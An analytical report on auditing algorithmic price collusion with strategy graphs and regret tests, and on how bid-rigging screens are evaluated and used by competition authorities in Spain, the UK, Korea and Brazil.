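*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) proposes an audit that needs no information about costs or sales. An authority freezes the competing sellers' algorithms and works out what each would charge after every possible combination of last-round prices. With two sellers and 15 possible prices each, there are 225 combinations. The authority draws each combination as a point, with an arrow to the one that would follow it. The arrows eventually lead to a point or loop that repeats forever, called an attractor.

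When sellers compete, most points can lead straight to the competitive prices. When they collude, a price cut has to trigger punishment before high prices return, so many paths run through the same few points. To work out what to measure, Eschenbaum and Meylahn started with a small three-price game in which they knew all 101 equilibria. In one competitive equilibrium, every point led directly to the attractor, while in two collusive ones, every path passed through a single punishment point.

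They then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning algorithms and compared the graphs with the collusion index. They repeated the comparison with a different learning algorithm, and with a set in which half the pairs were algorithms that had not trained together. The table gives the correlations, where 0 means no linear relation and +1 or −1 a perfect one.

| Measure | 1,800 Q-learning pairs | 600 pairs, different algorithm | 1,000 pairs, half rematched |
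|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum betweenness: most paths through any one point outside the attractor | +0.67 | +0.66 | +0.69 |
| Attractor in-degree: average number of arrows leading directly into each attractor point | −0.67 | −0.41 | −0.60 |
| Average number of steps to the attractor | +0.57 | +0.55 | +0.18 |
| Number of separate attractors | −0.13 | −0.48 | −0.48 |

Maximum betweenness is the most consistent of these measures. Among the pairs that gave the most weight to future profits and had an index above 0.8, the median was 223 out of a possible 224, so nearly every path went through one point. But its correlation with the index was 0.67, which accounts for just under half of the index's variation, and many pairs were far from the trend. Eschenbaum and Meylahn offer no cut-off and describe the method as a screen, since a bottleneck may also reflect an operational constraint or an arbitrary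 response to a situation that was rare in training.

The method can also miss collusion that relies on permanent punishment. If one price cut ends the high prices for good, the collusive prices form a separate part of the graph, and the measures describe only the largest part. Of the 28 equilibria in the small game that counted as competitive, 27 had such a hidden collusive branch. The trained algorithms rarely behaved this way.

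### How much access an auditor needs

| Audit | What the auditor needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | The program and its stored values | Reveals little about neural networks |
| Test inputs | A working copy of the algorithm | Covers few possible situations |
| Regret audit | A log of price probabilities, prices and sales, plus a range for the cost | Needs very long logs, and a wide cost range can clear a colluding seller |
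| Strategy graph | Answers from frozen copies of all the competing algorithms | Becomes impractical as sellers, prices and memory increase |

The regret audit reveals the least about a firm's software, and a regulator can run it on one seller without the cooperation of the others. But it tests only one run of the program. Hartline and colleagues give the example of a seller that secretly flips a coin to choose between a collusive and a competitive algorithm. The seller passes if the competitive one runs. They prove that no audit of the log alone can reliably estimate the regret of the program as a whole, so a pass for one shop would not certify the same pricing product for every other shop that buys it.

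A strategy graph describes responses that never occurred in the market, but to build one the auditor needs the competitors' actual algorithms. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn paired algorithms that had trained with different partners, the average collusion index fell from 0.65 to 0.14. An auditor who tested a seller's algorithm against a stand-in could therefore see competition where the real pair would collude. The authority would also have to check that the frozen copies match the software in use. The number of combinations of past prices also grows fast, and exceeds 11 million for three sellers that each choose among 15 prices and remember two rounds.

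AI agents built on language models would complicate both audits. The same prompt can produce different prices, so an agent's responses may not form a graph with one arrow from each point. The regret audit can handle random prices, but an agent that only writes down a price may leave no record of how likely the alternatives were. The 2025 paper suggests estimating those probabilities from the prices an algorithm posted over a period. This works if the algorithm's behaviour changes slowly, but the paper leaves open how to check that from the data.

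## Tests of screens on cartels already proven

Researchers test algorithm audits mostly in simulated markets, but they can test bid-rigging screens on real tenders, because authorities and courts have proven many cartels and often established when they began and ended. A good screen should flag the tenders from the years when a cartel operated and no others.

### The standard test

Harrington and Imhof describe the usual procedure.

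1. Researchers collect tenders from a market that had a proven cartel. They label tenders from the cartel period as collusive and tenders from before or after it as competitive.
2. They calculate markers for each tender, such as the coefficient of variation.
3. They split the tenders at random, for example 75% for training and 25% for testing.
4. A machine-learning program looks for combinations of markers that separate the two labels in the training data.
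5. The researchers apply the resulting model to the test data. Its accuracy is the share of tenders it labels correctly.
6. They repeat the process, perhaps 100 times, with new random splits and average the results.

Huber and Imhof (2019), in *Machine learning with screens for detecting bid-rigging cartels*, tested screens on 584 Swiss construction tenders and reached an accuracy of 84%. The two most informative screens were the coefficient of variation and the normalised distance, which is the gap between the two lowest bids divided by the average gap between neighbouring bids.

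A random split makes the test fairly easy, because tenders from the same cartel end up in both the training and the test data. An authority looking for an unknown cartel has no labelled examples of that cartel's bids to train the model on.

### Seventy-three cartels in seven countries

Fazekas, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *Public procurement cartels*, ran both the easy test and harder ones. They matched court records on 73 cartels with public contract data from Bulgaria, France, Hungary, Latvia, Portugal, Spain and Sweden for 2004 to 2021. They found 6,548 contracts that cartel members won while their cartel was active, and 71% of these contracts were from Spain.

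The comparison group was 9,068 contracts that the same firms won after the authorities had exposed the cartel. Because the firms are the same, the model cannot succeed just by learning what sort of company joins a cartel. But the comparison contracts are all later, so the model may partly be learning how markets or record-keeping changed over time.

The collusive labels are also rough. Very few contracts matched the court records on firm, date and buyer, so the researchers matched only on firm and date. Any contract that a convicted firm won during the cartel period counts as collusive, even if the cartel didn't cover that product.

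Most of the countries did not publish losing bids, which ruled out the coefficient of variation and the relative distance. The researchers used other markers instead:

- the final price relative to the buyer's estimate
- the number of bids, and how often a firm was the only bidder
- the number of different buyers and product markets a firm won contracts in, relative to its total number of contracts
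- subcontracting and joint bids
- how far the first digits of prices departed from Benford's law, under which about 30% of the numbers in many kinds of data begin with 1

They added each firm's size and sector, and compared four kinds of model. A random forest, which combined the votes of 1,000 decision trees, was the most accurate on the easy test. Each tree learns from a different random sample of the data and sorts contracts through a series of simple questions about the markers.

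| What the researchers held back | Accuracy | AUC | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random contracts | 84% | 0.90 | 12% |
| Whole cartels | 72% | 0.66 | 43% |
| Whole countries | 69% | 0.58 | 20% |

The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen collusive contract a higher score than a randomly chosen competitive one. Guessing would give 0.5. When Fazekas and colleagues trained and tested a model on a single cartel, as most earlier studies had done, accuracy rose to between 93% and 97%.

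They report 70–84% accuracy and conclude that such models are ready for real use. The lower end of that range is weak evidence for this, because always guessing the more common label in each contract's country would be right 68% of the time. On cartels it had not seen, the random forest was right 72% of the time and wrongly flagged 43% of the competitive contracts. A gradient boosting model did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.71 and a false-positive rate of 38%. No model had an AUC above 0.60 on unseen countries.

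In a simpler model, firm size and sector alone explained 8–14% of the variation in the labels, and adding the markers raised this to 27%. The most useful markers were the number of bids, the departure from Benford's law, and the numbers of buyers and markets. Yearly averages for a firm were more informative than figures for a single contract.

The model gave higher scores to firms whose tenders attracted very few or very many bids than to firms in between. A rule that flagged only tenders with few bids would therefore miss many cartels that rely on cover bids.

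### Cartels with outsiders

Huber and Imhof studied cartels that included every bidder. When outsiders also bid, a single honest bid can hide the pattern. Suppose four cartel members submit the bids from tender B in the earlier example (100, 104, 105 and 106) and an outsider bids 125. The coefficient of variation rises from 2.5% to 9.0%, and the relative distance falls from 4 to 0.4. The Swiss rule of thumb would flag the four cartel bids on their own, but it clears the tender when the outsider's bid is included.

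Wallimann and colleagues deal with this by calculating the markers for every possible group of three or four bids in a tender. They give the model the lowest, highest, mean and median value of each marker across these groups. The five bids in the example form five groups of four, and the group without the outsider still has a coefficient of variation of 2.5%.

The first test used 149 rigged tenders from Ticino, with simulated honest bids added to each. With three added bids per tender, the rule of thumb caught only 15% of the rigged tenders. With five, a random forest was 76% accurate using ordinary markers and 86% accurate when it also used the group markers.

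The improvement was smaller with real outsiders. In data from See-Gaster and the canton of Graubünden, including 287 tenders where outsiders bid against a cartel, accuracy was 61–77% with ordinary markers and 67–84% with group markers. Both methods did worse as the share of outside bids grew, whereas the group markers had held up well in the simulation. Wallimann and colleagues think the real cartels sometimes reacted to outsiders by competing. The See-Gaster firms did openly discuss which contracts to leave free for competition. Simulated outsiders cannot provoke this reaction, so tests that use them probably overstate a screen's accuracy.

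### Moving a screen to another market

An authority that has proven few cartels may have to borrow a model trained elsewhere. Harrington and Imhof report a test of this on road-building tenders from Switzerland and from Okinawa in Japan. The markers have different normal levels in the two countries, and a random forest trained on data from one was 57–62% accurate in the other. An ensemble, which combines several kinds of model, was 82–87% accurate.

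Subtracting each country's average from its markers improved the results. But if most tenders in the new country are rigged, the average will mainly reflect the cartel, and rigged bids will look normal.

Imhof and colleagues ran a broader test in 2025 on 13 markets in seven countries. Their model is a graph network, which classifies each tender partly by the tenders most like it. Two tenders count as similar if they were close in time and had mostly the same bidders. If firms A, B, C and D bid for one contract and A, B, C and E bid for another, the two tenders share three of five bidders, a similarity of 0.6. When most of a group of similar tenders look suspicious, the model can flag one that would not look suspicious on its own.

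The researchers trained the model on all but one market and tested it on the one left out. Across eight Swiss and Okinawan markets, average accuracy was 91%, compared with 76% for an ensemble that analysed each tender separately. With markets from Brazil, Finland and Sweden added, the averages were 84% and 74%. Accuracy varied widely between markets. The researchers also trained the model on all eleven markets and tested it on the school milk market in Ohio.

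| Market | Collusive tenders flagged | Competitive tenders flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss market A | 398 of 490 (81%) | 3 of 302 (1%) |
| Finland, road building | 132 of 161 (82%) | 98 of 310 (32%) |
| Brazil, oil infrastructure | 16 of 32 (50%) | 15 of 68 (22%) |
| Ohio, school milk | 44 of 200 (22%) | 186 of 692 (27%) |

In Ohio the model flagged competitive tenders more often than collusive ones. Imhof and colleagues suggest that a model may transfer more easily to the same industry in another country than to a different industry.

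Judging tenders by their neighbours can also lead a model to flag competitive ones. In another Swiss market, a small group of firms kept bidding against one another after their cartel ended, and the model flagged 23 of 38 competitive tenders. The researchers think the cartel's last tenders affected how the model judged the later ones. If so, firms could keep triggering alerts after they stop colluding.

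The 91% figure is probably somewhat too high as a forecast for a new market. It comes from the combination of training settings that did best, out of many tried, on the markets held back from training. Average accuracy across those combinations ranged from 79% to 91%. An authority screening a new market would not know which settings suited it.

They also ran the model on 1,245 road contracts in California, where nobody has uncovered a cartel. It flagged 78 when the researchers labelled the tenders as competitive and 11 when they labelled them as collusive. These labels should not affect a prediction, and the researchers do not explain the difference.

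### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose an authority screens 10,000 tenders, of which 2%, or 200, are rigged. A screen with 80% recall flags 160 of the rigged tenders. The number of false alerts depends on what share of the 9,800 honest tenders it also flags.

| False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 | 1,960 | 7.5% |
| 5% | 160 | 490 | 25% |
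| 1% | 160 | 98 | 62% |

Accuracy is a poor measure of these screens. The screen in the top row is 80% accurate, but more than nine in ten of its alerts are false. A screen that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate but would catch no cartels.

This problem doesn't show up in retrospective tests because they contain far more collusion than a typical market probably does. In one of Fazekas and colleagues' test sets, 40% of the contracts were collusive, and the random forest's precision was 80%. At the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would be 11% in a market where 2% of contracts were rigged. *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats* (Imhof and Wallimann, 2021) classified groups of firms instead of tenders and was right about 90% of the time or more, but on data balanced so that half the groups were collusive.

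The figures would be even worse for unknown cartels. Fazekas and colleagues' lowest false-positive rate on unseen cartels was 35%. At that rate, a screen that caught all 200 rigged tenders would also flag 3,430 honest ones, so only about one alert in 18 would be correct.

The same problem affects their most striking claim, that roughly a third of about 3.3 million contracts went to firms engaged in potentially collusive behaviour. Their best model gave these contracts an average score of 44%, close to the 42% of training contracts labelled collusive. This is expected, because a model's scores depend on how common collusion was in its training data. When they added contracts from before the cartels to the training data as further competitive examples, the average score fell.

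The top third of contracts had scores above 64%. Even if a score of 64% is exactly right for the training data, the evidence behind it multiplies the odds of collusion by only about 2.5. In a market where 2% of contracts are rigged, that raises the probability to about 5%. The scores may still be useful for deciding where to look first, but they cannot show how common cartels are.

An authority can reduce false alerts by raising the score threshold for flagging a tender. But Huber and Imhof found that missed cartels then increase much faster than false alerts fall. Matching the bottom row of the table would therefore take a better screen, not just a higher threshold. The graph network came close to that row in Swiss market A, although 302 competitive tenders are too few to tell a false-positive rate of 1% from 2%. At 2%, precision would drop from 62% to 45%.

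Looking for repeated alerts helps more. Harrington and Imhof suggest a closer examination when a model flags more than half the tenders in a region or among a group of firms. Suppose a group has bid in 20 tenders, and the screen flags 80% of rigged tenders and 20% of honest ones. If its errors are independent, the chance that it flags more than half the group's tenders is less than one in a thousand if the group is honest, and more than 99% if the group rigged them all. Harrington and Imhof also suggest tighter scrutiny when the share flagged is between 20% and 50%. An honest group's share would be 20% on average, so many innocent firms would fall into that band.

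However, the errors are unlikely to be independent, because an innocent cause such as a shared subcontractor or AI model can affect one tender after another. Repeated alerts rule out bad luck, but an investigator still has to rule out innocent causes like these.

### Wrong labels and missing cartels

Retrospective tests assume that the labels are correct, but tenders are often labelled competitive only because nobody proved a cartel. In Okinawa's market for the smallest contracts, the graph network of Imhof and colleagues flagged 36 of 143 tenders held after the cartel investigation. The researchers suggest that many of these flags may be correct, because earlier work had found signs that rigging continued in the north of the island. But that work also relied on a statistical screen, so it cannot independently confirm the flags.

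Some collusive labels in Okinawa are uncertain too. The Japanese authority established collusion only in the market for the largest contracts. The main evidence that the other three markets were rigged before the investigation comes from a screen, which classified 90% of their tenders as collusive, including tenders with no sanctioned bidder. High accuracy in those markets therefore partly means that a screen's results match those of another screen.

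In the Swedish data, the collusive tenders come from the west and south between 1995 and 2000, and the competitive ones from the north between 2002 and 2009. A model could therefore separate them fairly well by picking up regional differences in bidding.

Undetected cartels are a bigger problem, since they cannot appear in the data as cartels. Fazekas and colleagues acknowledge that sophisticated cartels may be missing from their data. If so, a recall of 81% means that the model finds 81% of the contracts of cartels like those already caught, and its recall for all cartels could be much lower.

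Retraining can make this bias worse. Fazekas and colleagues recommend that authorities feed the results of new investigations back into their models. If the model chose which firms to investigate, most of the new examples will resemble the old ones. The model will then score better on each new test without getting better at finding other kinds of cartel.

The cartels in these tests were also agreements among people, many of whom had little reason to expect a screen. The Swiss authority decided to develop one only in 2008, three years after the Ticino cartel ended and a year before the See-Gaster cartel did. Firms that know about a screen may bid differently. A model trained on such cartels is fitted to the bids of people who met regularly and had a list of contracts to divide, and the Ohio result suggests that it may not work even on a human cartel in another market, such as milk. Its accuracy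 on road builders is therefore weak evidence of how well it would detect collusion between AI agents.

### Testing a screen before the answer is known

A stronger test is to apply the screen before anyone knows whether there is a cartel, and the See-Gaster case came close to this. Imhof, Karagök and Rutz analysed procurement data from the canton of St. Gallen for 2004 to 2010 without knowing of any cartel in it, and their screen flagged firms in one of the canton's eight regions. According to Wallimann and colleagues, the Swiss authority opened an investigation in 2013 based mainly on this analysis and fined the firms in 2016.

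The investigation began with six firms, and the authority added two more six months later. The screen had missed one because that firm did not bid for the canton's contracts, and the other because it was small and took part in too few suspicious tenders. The case shows that a screen can find a real cartel and most of its members. One success is not enough to tell how often such alerts are right, and the case provides no evidence about rigged tenders that the screen cleared.

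An authority could estimate those by investigating a random sample of unflagged tenders. In the earlier example with a false-positive rate of 20%, the screen clears 7,880 tenders, of which 40, or about one in 200, are rigged. A random sample of 200 would contain no rigged tenders about 36% of the time, and the authority would need to examine nearly 2,000 to find ten. It could save effort by sampling more heavily among tenders that almost triggered an alert and correcting for the uneven sampling in the estimate.

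The law may limit such audits. Imhof and colleagues note that authorities need a specific suspicion against identifiable firms to justify a dawn raid, and a randomly chosen tender provides none. The auditors would have to rely on weaker tools, such as voluntary interviews and the buyer's records, and could easily miss a well-hidden cartel. If they did, the estimate of missed cases would be too low.

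Registering predictions in advance would be cheaper. Before an investigation starts, the authority would record the model's version, its alert cut-off, and the firms and tenders it flagged. Nobody could then adjust the settings to fit the investigation's result. The authority could do the same for investigations that begin with a whistleblower or a complaint, which would show how often the screen flags cartels that came to light in other ways. Investigators should not see the predictions until they have reached their own conclusions, because they might otherwise search harder for evidence against flagged firms.

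## Bid-rigging screens in use by competition authorities

Researchers who test a screen on a proven cartel already know that bids were rigged, but an authority screening current tenders has to investigate to find out whether an alert was right. It then needs evidence that will satisfy a court. Spain, the UK, South Korea and Brazil have built screens for public tenders, with different data and different results.

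### Spain's BRAVA

Spain's competition authority, the CNMC, began building a database of public tenders in 2015. Its staff describe the database in Spain's note for the OECD's *Ex Officio Investigations* (2024). By August 2024 the database held more than 3.5 million contracts, mainly from the national platform where public bodies publish tenders. Since 2023 the CNMC has also had access to official company records, which show who owns and runs each bidder.

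The CNMC also receives the losing bids through a private channel, which it prefers to publishing them. In Spain's note for the OECD's *Competition and Corruption in Public Procurement* (2026), CNMC staff warn that if buyers published every bidder's name and offer, cartel members could more easily check whether the others had kept to the agreement.

Before it had data on losing bids, the CNMC screened tenders case by case with simpler statistics, as it explained to the OECD in 2022. The new data allowed it to build BRAVA (Bid Rigging Algorithm for Vigilance in Antitrust).

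1. Staff label bids from tenders with established collusion as collusive, and add other bids that they consider competitive.
2. They calculate more than 20 screens. Some come from academic research, and the CNMC's analysts devised others from their own experience of collusion and corruption. A few describe the network of bidders, such as which firms tend to appear together.
3. They use the labelled bids to train and test several machine-learning models.
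4. They run the trained models on the rest of the database, where BRAVA classifies each bid as probably collusive or probably competitive.

The staff say BRAVA had success rates of at least 90% in tests. They give no false-positive rate and do not explain whether bids from the same cartel could appear in both the training and test sets. If so, the test was the easy kind, and BRAVA would probably do worse on a cartel it had not seen.

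Many Spanish tenders also give BRAVA few bids to compare. In 2023, 44% of procedures had a single bidder, and the average number of bidders fell from 4.09 in 2019 to 2.9 in 2024. When there is only one bid, BRAVA has to rely on other information, such as the bidder's owners and the tenders it did not enter.

### Which sanctions BRAVA contributed to

In February 2026 the CNMC's president, Cani Fernández, said that the authority had already used BRAVA in cases that ended in sanctions. *Levelling the playing field*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, reports her statement but does not name the cases. The dates of Spanish decisions narrow down which cases she could have meant.

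The CNMC decided ten bid-rigging cases between 2021 and 2025, and since 2021 it has imposed more than €414 million in fines for bid rigging. Nearly half of that sum comes from one 2022 decision against six large construction groups. BRAVA probably played little part in that case, because the CNMC was only then gaining access to the losing bids that BRAVA needs.

A case against four travel agencies is a likelier candidate. It was the only bid-rigging cartel decision in 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *Spanish competition enforcement in 2025 and outlook for 2026*. Business Travel News Europe's *Spanish competition authority fines four TMCs over public sector tender* reports that the CNMC fined each agency €630,000 over a tender for the Bank of Spain, and fined three of them a further €60,000 to €220,000 over a second contract. The investigation began in 2023, about a year before CNMC staff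 described BRAVA as fully in production. An early version may have helped open the case, but BRAVA seems more likely to have supported an investigation already under way.

In February 2026, the CNMC (2026) announced an investigation of 11 engineering consultancies for allegedly dividing up public contracts, two years after it first inspected some of their offices. At that pace, a case prompted by BRAVA in 2024 would probably not have ended by then.

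In 2025 the CNMC also examined 19 cases that began when a public buyer reported signs of collusion. Clifford Chance's *Analysis of antitrust trends in Spain in 2025 and what to expect* (2026) describes closer cooperation with buyers as key to better detection. CNMC staff give two uses for BRAVA: checking such reports and whistleblower tips, and searching whole sectors without a tip, especially for stable cartels whose members have little reason to confess. Fernández's statement is good evidence that BRAVA has been useful, but it doesn't show whether the tool has ever found a cartel that nobody had reported.

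In May 2025 the technology company Altia (2025) announced a two-year, €1.79 million contract to develop and maintain the CNMC's AI and data-analysis tools. The CNMC has also started work on ATENEA, an AI agent that would analyse and interpret what BRAVA flags. ATENEA would do part of the review between an alert and an investigation, where an analyst who knows the market can currently spot an innocent explanation.

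### The UK's tool for public buyers

The CMA released its first screen in 2017 for public bodies to run on their own tenders. UKAuthority's *Competition and Markets Authority produces cartel tool* (2017) describes the software, which the CMA developed with a data company called Spend Network. A buyer loaded the invitation to tender and all the bids. The software tested the number and pattern of bidders and the prices, checked the documents for signs of shared authorship or a bid made with little effort, and then produced a suspicion score.

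This design avoided the problem of missing data on losing bids, since every buyer has the bids it received. But each buyer could examine only its own tenders. If four builders rig one road contract in each of four neighbouring districts and take turns winning, each district has a record of only one tender, and the rotation is visible only when someone combines the four records.

An investigation also depended on a busy official deciding to load the files, interpret the score and report the suspicion to the CMA. Public Finance's *CMA launches tool to stop cartels profiting from public cash* (2017) quotes a CMA director as saying that bid rigging can cost taxpayers millions of pounds, but a buyer that ran the software took on extra work for a saving that might never appear in its own budget.

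Nine years later, the CMA's *Rigged bids, real costs* (2026) describes similar problems. The CMA writes that procurement officials often lack the time, data or analytical tools to compare bidders across contracts, and that officials dealing with firms that work with several public bodies see only part of those firms' activity. The report lists seven completed bid-rigging cases since 2014, with more than £129 million in fines, but does not mention the 2017 tool.

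### The UK's second attempt

The CMA's analysts developed its second tool, the Bid Rigging Intelligence Tool (BRIT), and run it themselves to scan tender data from many contracts at once. The CMA announced a trial in January 2025, and its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, described the pilot with one government department as a success, according to DLA Piper's *CMA unveils AI-powered tool to combat bid-rigging in public procurement* (2025). By September 2026 the pilots included the departments for education, justice, and work and pensions, and the CMA was exploring the use of defence data.

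The pilots have begun to produce enforcement leads, which Cardell (2026) calls promising in *Rigged bids, real costs*, a blog post published with the report. The CMA has not said how many leads it has, how many alerts it examined to get them, or which markers BRIT uses. It describes no completed case that began with BRIT.

The CMA does not link the pilots to an open investigation into roofing and other building work at schools eligible for a Department for Education fund. The department is one of BRIT's partners, so the pilots could have prompted the investigation, but a report from a school or a competitor could equally well have done so.

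BRIT's main limitation is its data. The UK's central procurement platform publishes the winners of contracts but does not collect losing bids. Individual public bodies may have them, often in a form that is hard to extract. The CMA therefore has to negotiate with one department at a time, and a small buyer may have too few tenders to analyse separately. The CMA wants the government to require every public body to keep all bids in a machine-readable form that authorities can pool. Like the CNMC, it thinks the sensitive parts should remain confidential.

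The CMA supports its request with an estimate that bid rigging costs UK taxpayers about £1 billion a year. The estimate assumes that cartels affect 2% of the roughly £400 billion spent on procurement and raise prices by 20%. It does not come from BRIT. The CMA also cites Fazekas and colleagues' figure of a third of contracts, which has the flaws described earlier. With better data, the CMA might eventually be able to measure the share of spending affected instead of assuming 2%, but only if it also checked some of the tenders that BRIT cleared.

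### Korea's long record with a simple score

The Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) has run its Bid Rigging Indicator Analysis System (BRIAS) since 2006. According to Korea's note for the OECD's *Competition and Corruption in Public Procurement* (2026), the system draws data from 16 electronic procurement platforms, covering 1,042 public buyers. About 96% of public contracts in Korea go through such platforms, so the KFTC does not have to ask each buyer for its files.

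BRIAS scores tenders on three main indicators: how high the winning bid was relative to the price the buyer expected, how many firms took part, and whether the buyer had restricted who could bid. Staff select cases above a threshold score for further analysis and investigation. They also produce a report on the results twice a year and use it to choose which products to monitor.

The KFTC reports that it used BRIAS analyses to identify ten bid-rigging cases in eight years and penalised the firms. In one case, it fined five companies that supplied manhole covers to the state electricity company a total of 2.1 billion won (a little over £1 million). Of the four authorities, the KFTC makes the clearest public claim that alerts from a screen led to completed cases.

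Ten cases in eight years is few for a system that covers more than a thousand buyers. The KFTC does not report how many tenders passed the threshold, so the ten cases could have come from a few dozen alerts or from many thousands. It also acknowledges that insider reports are often the decisive trigger for an investigation.

Part of the difficulty is that BRIAS has collected only the final result of each tender, and cartels can make earlier rounds fail on purpose. Members of a Spanish aerial firefighting cartel sometimes all declined to bid, so that the buyer had to offer the contract again on better terms. A record of the final round alone would show an ordinary award at a high price. An upgrade planned for 2026 adds data on every round, joint bids and networks of firms. It also groups products by the similarity of their descriptions, because Korean buyers do not share a single set of product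 codes.

### Brazil's Cérebro and the route to a search warrant

Brazil's competition authority, CADE, started its Cérebro ("brain") project in 2013. In Brazil's note for the OECD's *Ex officio Investigations* (2024), the agency's intelligence staff explain that they obtained the data through agreements with federal, state and local bodies and from Brazil's extensive public records. Outside consultants helped build the first tools. The project's analysts have since tested methods that group firms by their behaviour without labelled examples, which suits an authority that has few proven cartels to learn from. Cérebro's markers of possible bid-rigging include overlapping text in bid documents and file metadata, such as the same author listed on two supposed rivals' documents.

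The best-documented case concerns tenders for firefighters. The CMA writes that information from Cérebro led CADE to launch this investigation in 2018, but CADE's own staff trace it to a complaint, which they used Cérebro to check in 2015. Cérebro's tools found signs of collusion by 14 companies in more than 500 tenders. CADE used the results to obtain warrants and searched 13 of the companies in 2018. It opened formal proceedings in 2021, which were still in progress in 2024.

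The case shows how a screen can help CADE gather the evidence it needs to convict. CADE's tribunal usually wants direct evidence of an agreement, such as emails, spreadsheets or testimony, and has rarely convicted on economic evidence alone. But a pattern in the bids can help persuade a judge to allow a search, which may then find the direct evidence.

A newer case, Operation Novo Rumo, may be closer to independent detection. McCann FitzGerald attributes it to the discovery of unusual patterns among highway engineering firms. The operation led CADE to open proceedings in 2025 against 16 companies and 15 individuals over tenders worth an estimated $2.2 billion. The accusations are still unproven, and CADE used other screening tools alongside Cérebro, so the case does not yet show that Cérebro correctly detected bid-rigging.

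Between 2018 and 2022 the project moved from statistical screens towards dashboards that let investigators explore the data themselves. In 2022 it joined the unit that receives complaints. The project's staff now take part in investigations, and they say this helps them better understand what investigators need.

### What separated the tools that produced cases

| Tool | Data | Who acts on an alert | Reported results |
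|---|---|---|---|
| BRAVA, Spain | Pooled tenders, including losing bids | Authority's analysts and investigators | Used in sanctioned cases, not named |
| 2017 tool, UK | All bids, but only for the buyer's own tenders | The buyer, who could report to the CMA | No case credited to it |
| BRIT, UK | Data from a few departments | CMA's analysts and investigators | Leads |
| BRIAS, Korea | Final results from 1,042 buyers | KFTC staff | Ten penalised cases in eight years |
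| Cérebro, Brazil | Public records and data from agreements | CADE's intelligence unit | Searches at 13 companies, two large proceedings |

The Spanish, Korean and Brazilian authorities all combine tenders from many buyers and have staff who can turn an alert into an investigation. The buyers who used the UK's 2017 tool could do neither. They did have the losing bids, so having those bids is not enough. More advanced methods do not explain the difference either, since BRIAS has the simplest method and the most clearly documented cases. With BRIT, the CMA has the staff and the powers but still only part of the data.

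Five tools are too few to support a firm conclusion, and they differ in other ways. BRIAS is 20 years old and BRIT about two, and cartel cases take years, so BRIT's lack of completed cases may partly reflect its age. Some authorities have done well without a central screen. The US Procurement Collusion Strike Force, which links prosecutors, the FBI and government inspectors, trained over 39,000 people in its first five years and reported more than 145 criminal investigations and 60 guilty pleas and convictions. An authority with limited money might find more cartels by teaching buyers what to look for than by improving its software.

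Most authorities now ask for access to procurement data. Portugal's authority has had access to the national procurement database since 2018 and has since uncovered bid rigging in security services and high-voltage cables, while its own screening platform was still in development. Ireland is preparing a law to give its authority similar access. In June 2026 the German economics ministry adopted a draft law that would let the Federal Cartel Office screen procurement data without prior suspicion. The ministry believes that collusion cannot be reliably detected from data on winning bidders alone.

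In markets of AI agents, the main data problem would probably be legal access. The software that matches buyers' and sellers' agents would normally log every offer, including rejected ones, so nobody would have to reconstruct losing bids from scanned documents. But the logs would belong to the company running the marketplace. A regulator would need a legal right to obtain them and to combine logs from several marketplaces. Otherwise, its data would be as limited as a single public buyer's was in 2017.

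### How far a sanction validates a screen

A sanction is fairly strong evidence that a particular alert was correct, because the authority had to prove the cartel with other evidence. The CMA's 2023 case against ten demolition firms, for example, relied on emails, text messages and a notebook listing the compensation the firms owed one another. Evidence like this doesn't depend on a screen, unlike some of the labels in the Okinawan test data.

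A screen's alerts are more reliable when the authority already has reason to suspect the tenders it checks. In the earlier example, a screen that flagged 80% of rigged tenders and 20% of honest ones was right in only 7.5% of its alerts when it searched a whole market. Suppose an authority uses the same screen to check 100 complaints about different tenders, 30 of them justified. The screen flags 24 of the justified complaints and 14 of the others, so 63% of its alerts are correct. This share is higher only because the complaints had already narrowed the search to tenders that were more likely to be rigged.

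CADE's firefighter case and probably some of BRAVA's cases belong to this second kind of use. It is valuable because CADE's staff receive many complaints, most of them incomplete, and use data analysis to decide which to pursue. But it also creates errors. In the example, the screen fails to flag six justified complaints. If the authority dismissed every unflagged complaint, it would abandon six real cases, and only its successes would appear in its record.

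None of the four authorities publishes a count of alerts that led nowhere, and none can count the cartels its screen missed. Insiders sometimes reveal a cartel, as in Spain, where a member disclosed a firefighting cartel that had operated from 1999 to 2018 and kept minutes of its meetings. BRAVA did not exist at the time, so it did not miss this cartel. The CNMC could still run BRAVA on the cartel's later tenders to see whether it would have raised an alert, provided those tenders were not used as training examples.

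The CMA recommends that the UK government evaluate screening openly by tracking coverage, leads, referrals, investigations and savings, while keeping the methods secret from firms that might evade them. These five measures could all rise even if the screen missed the same cartels every year. Research that the CMA cites suggests that authorities discover fewer than a fifth of cartels. An evaluation would be more informative if it also recorded what started each case, how many alerts investigators closed without finding anything, and what they found in a sample of tenders that the screen had cleared.

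## What competition agencies report about their own tools

Spain, the UK, South Korea and Brazil are unusually open about their screens. According to the OECD, competition authorities often keep their screening secret for fear that firms would learn to evade it, and even those that acknowledge a screen rarely describe its scope. The broadest source on other agencies is the Stanford Computational Antitrust project's yearly survey, in which agencies describe their own tools. Computational antitrust is the use of data analysis and machine learning to enforce competition law.

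### Why the survey favours successes

The project invites its partner agencies to share their "advances" in adopting computational tools. *The Adoption of Computational Antitrust by Agencies* (Schrepel and Groza, 2023) uses that word for the second edition, and *Computational Antitrust Within Agencies* (Schrepel and Groza, 2024) uses it for the third. Each agency decides whether to reply and which tools to mention. An agency that worked on a screen for two years and got only false alarms would have no advance to share, so it could leave the screen out or skip the survey.

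The number of contributions fell from 26 in 2023 to 16 in 2024, then rose to 25 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Schrepel on The Next Five Years of Computational Antitrust* (2026), Thibault Schrepel, the law professor who directs the project, estimates that more than eighty agencies now use computational tools. If he is right, at least fifty of them are missing from the latest edition.

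The project also promotes the tools it surveys. In April, Stanford Computational Antitrust (2026) offered to help agencies build searchable systems from their past decisions. The survey is still a useful source on what the tools do, which agency staff know best, but it is a poor guide to how often the tools fail.

### What changed in the fifth edition

In the fifth edition of *Computational Antitrust Worldwide*, editors Schrepel and Ribera Martinez (2026) asked agencies what they had achieved with their tools that they could not have achieved without them. Some agencies named a case they would not have opened without the tool. Others said they could now examine a wider range of conduct.

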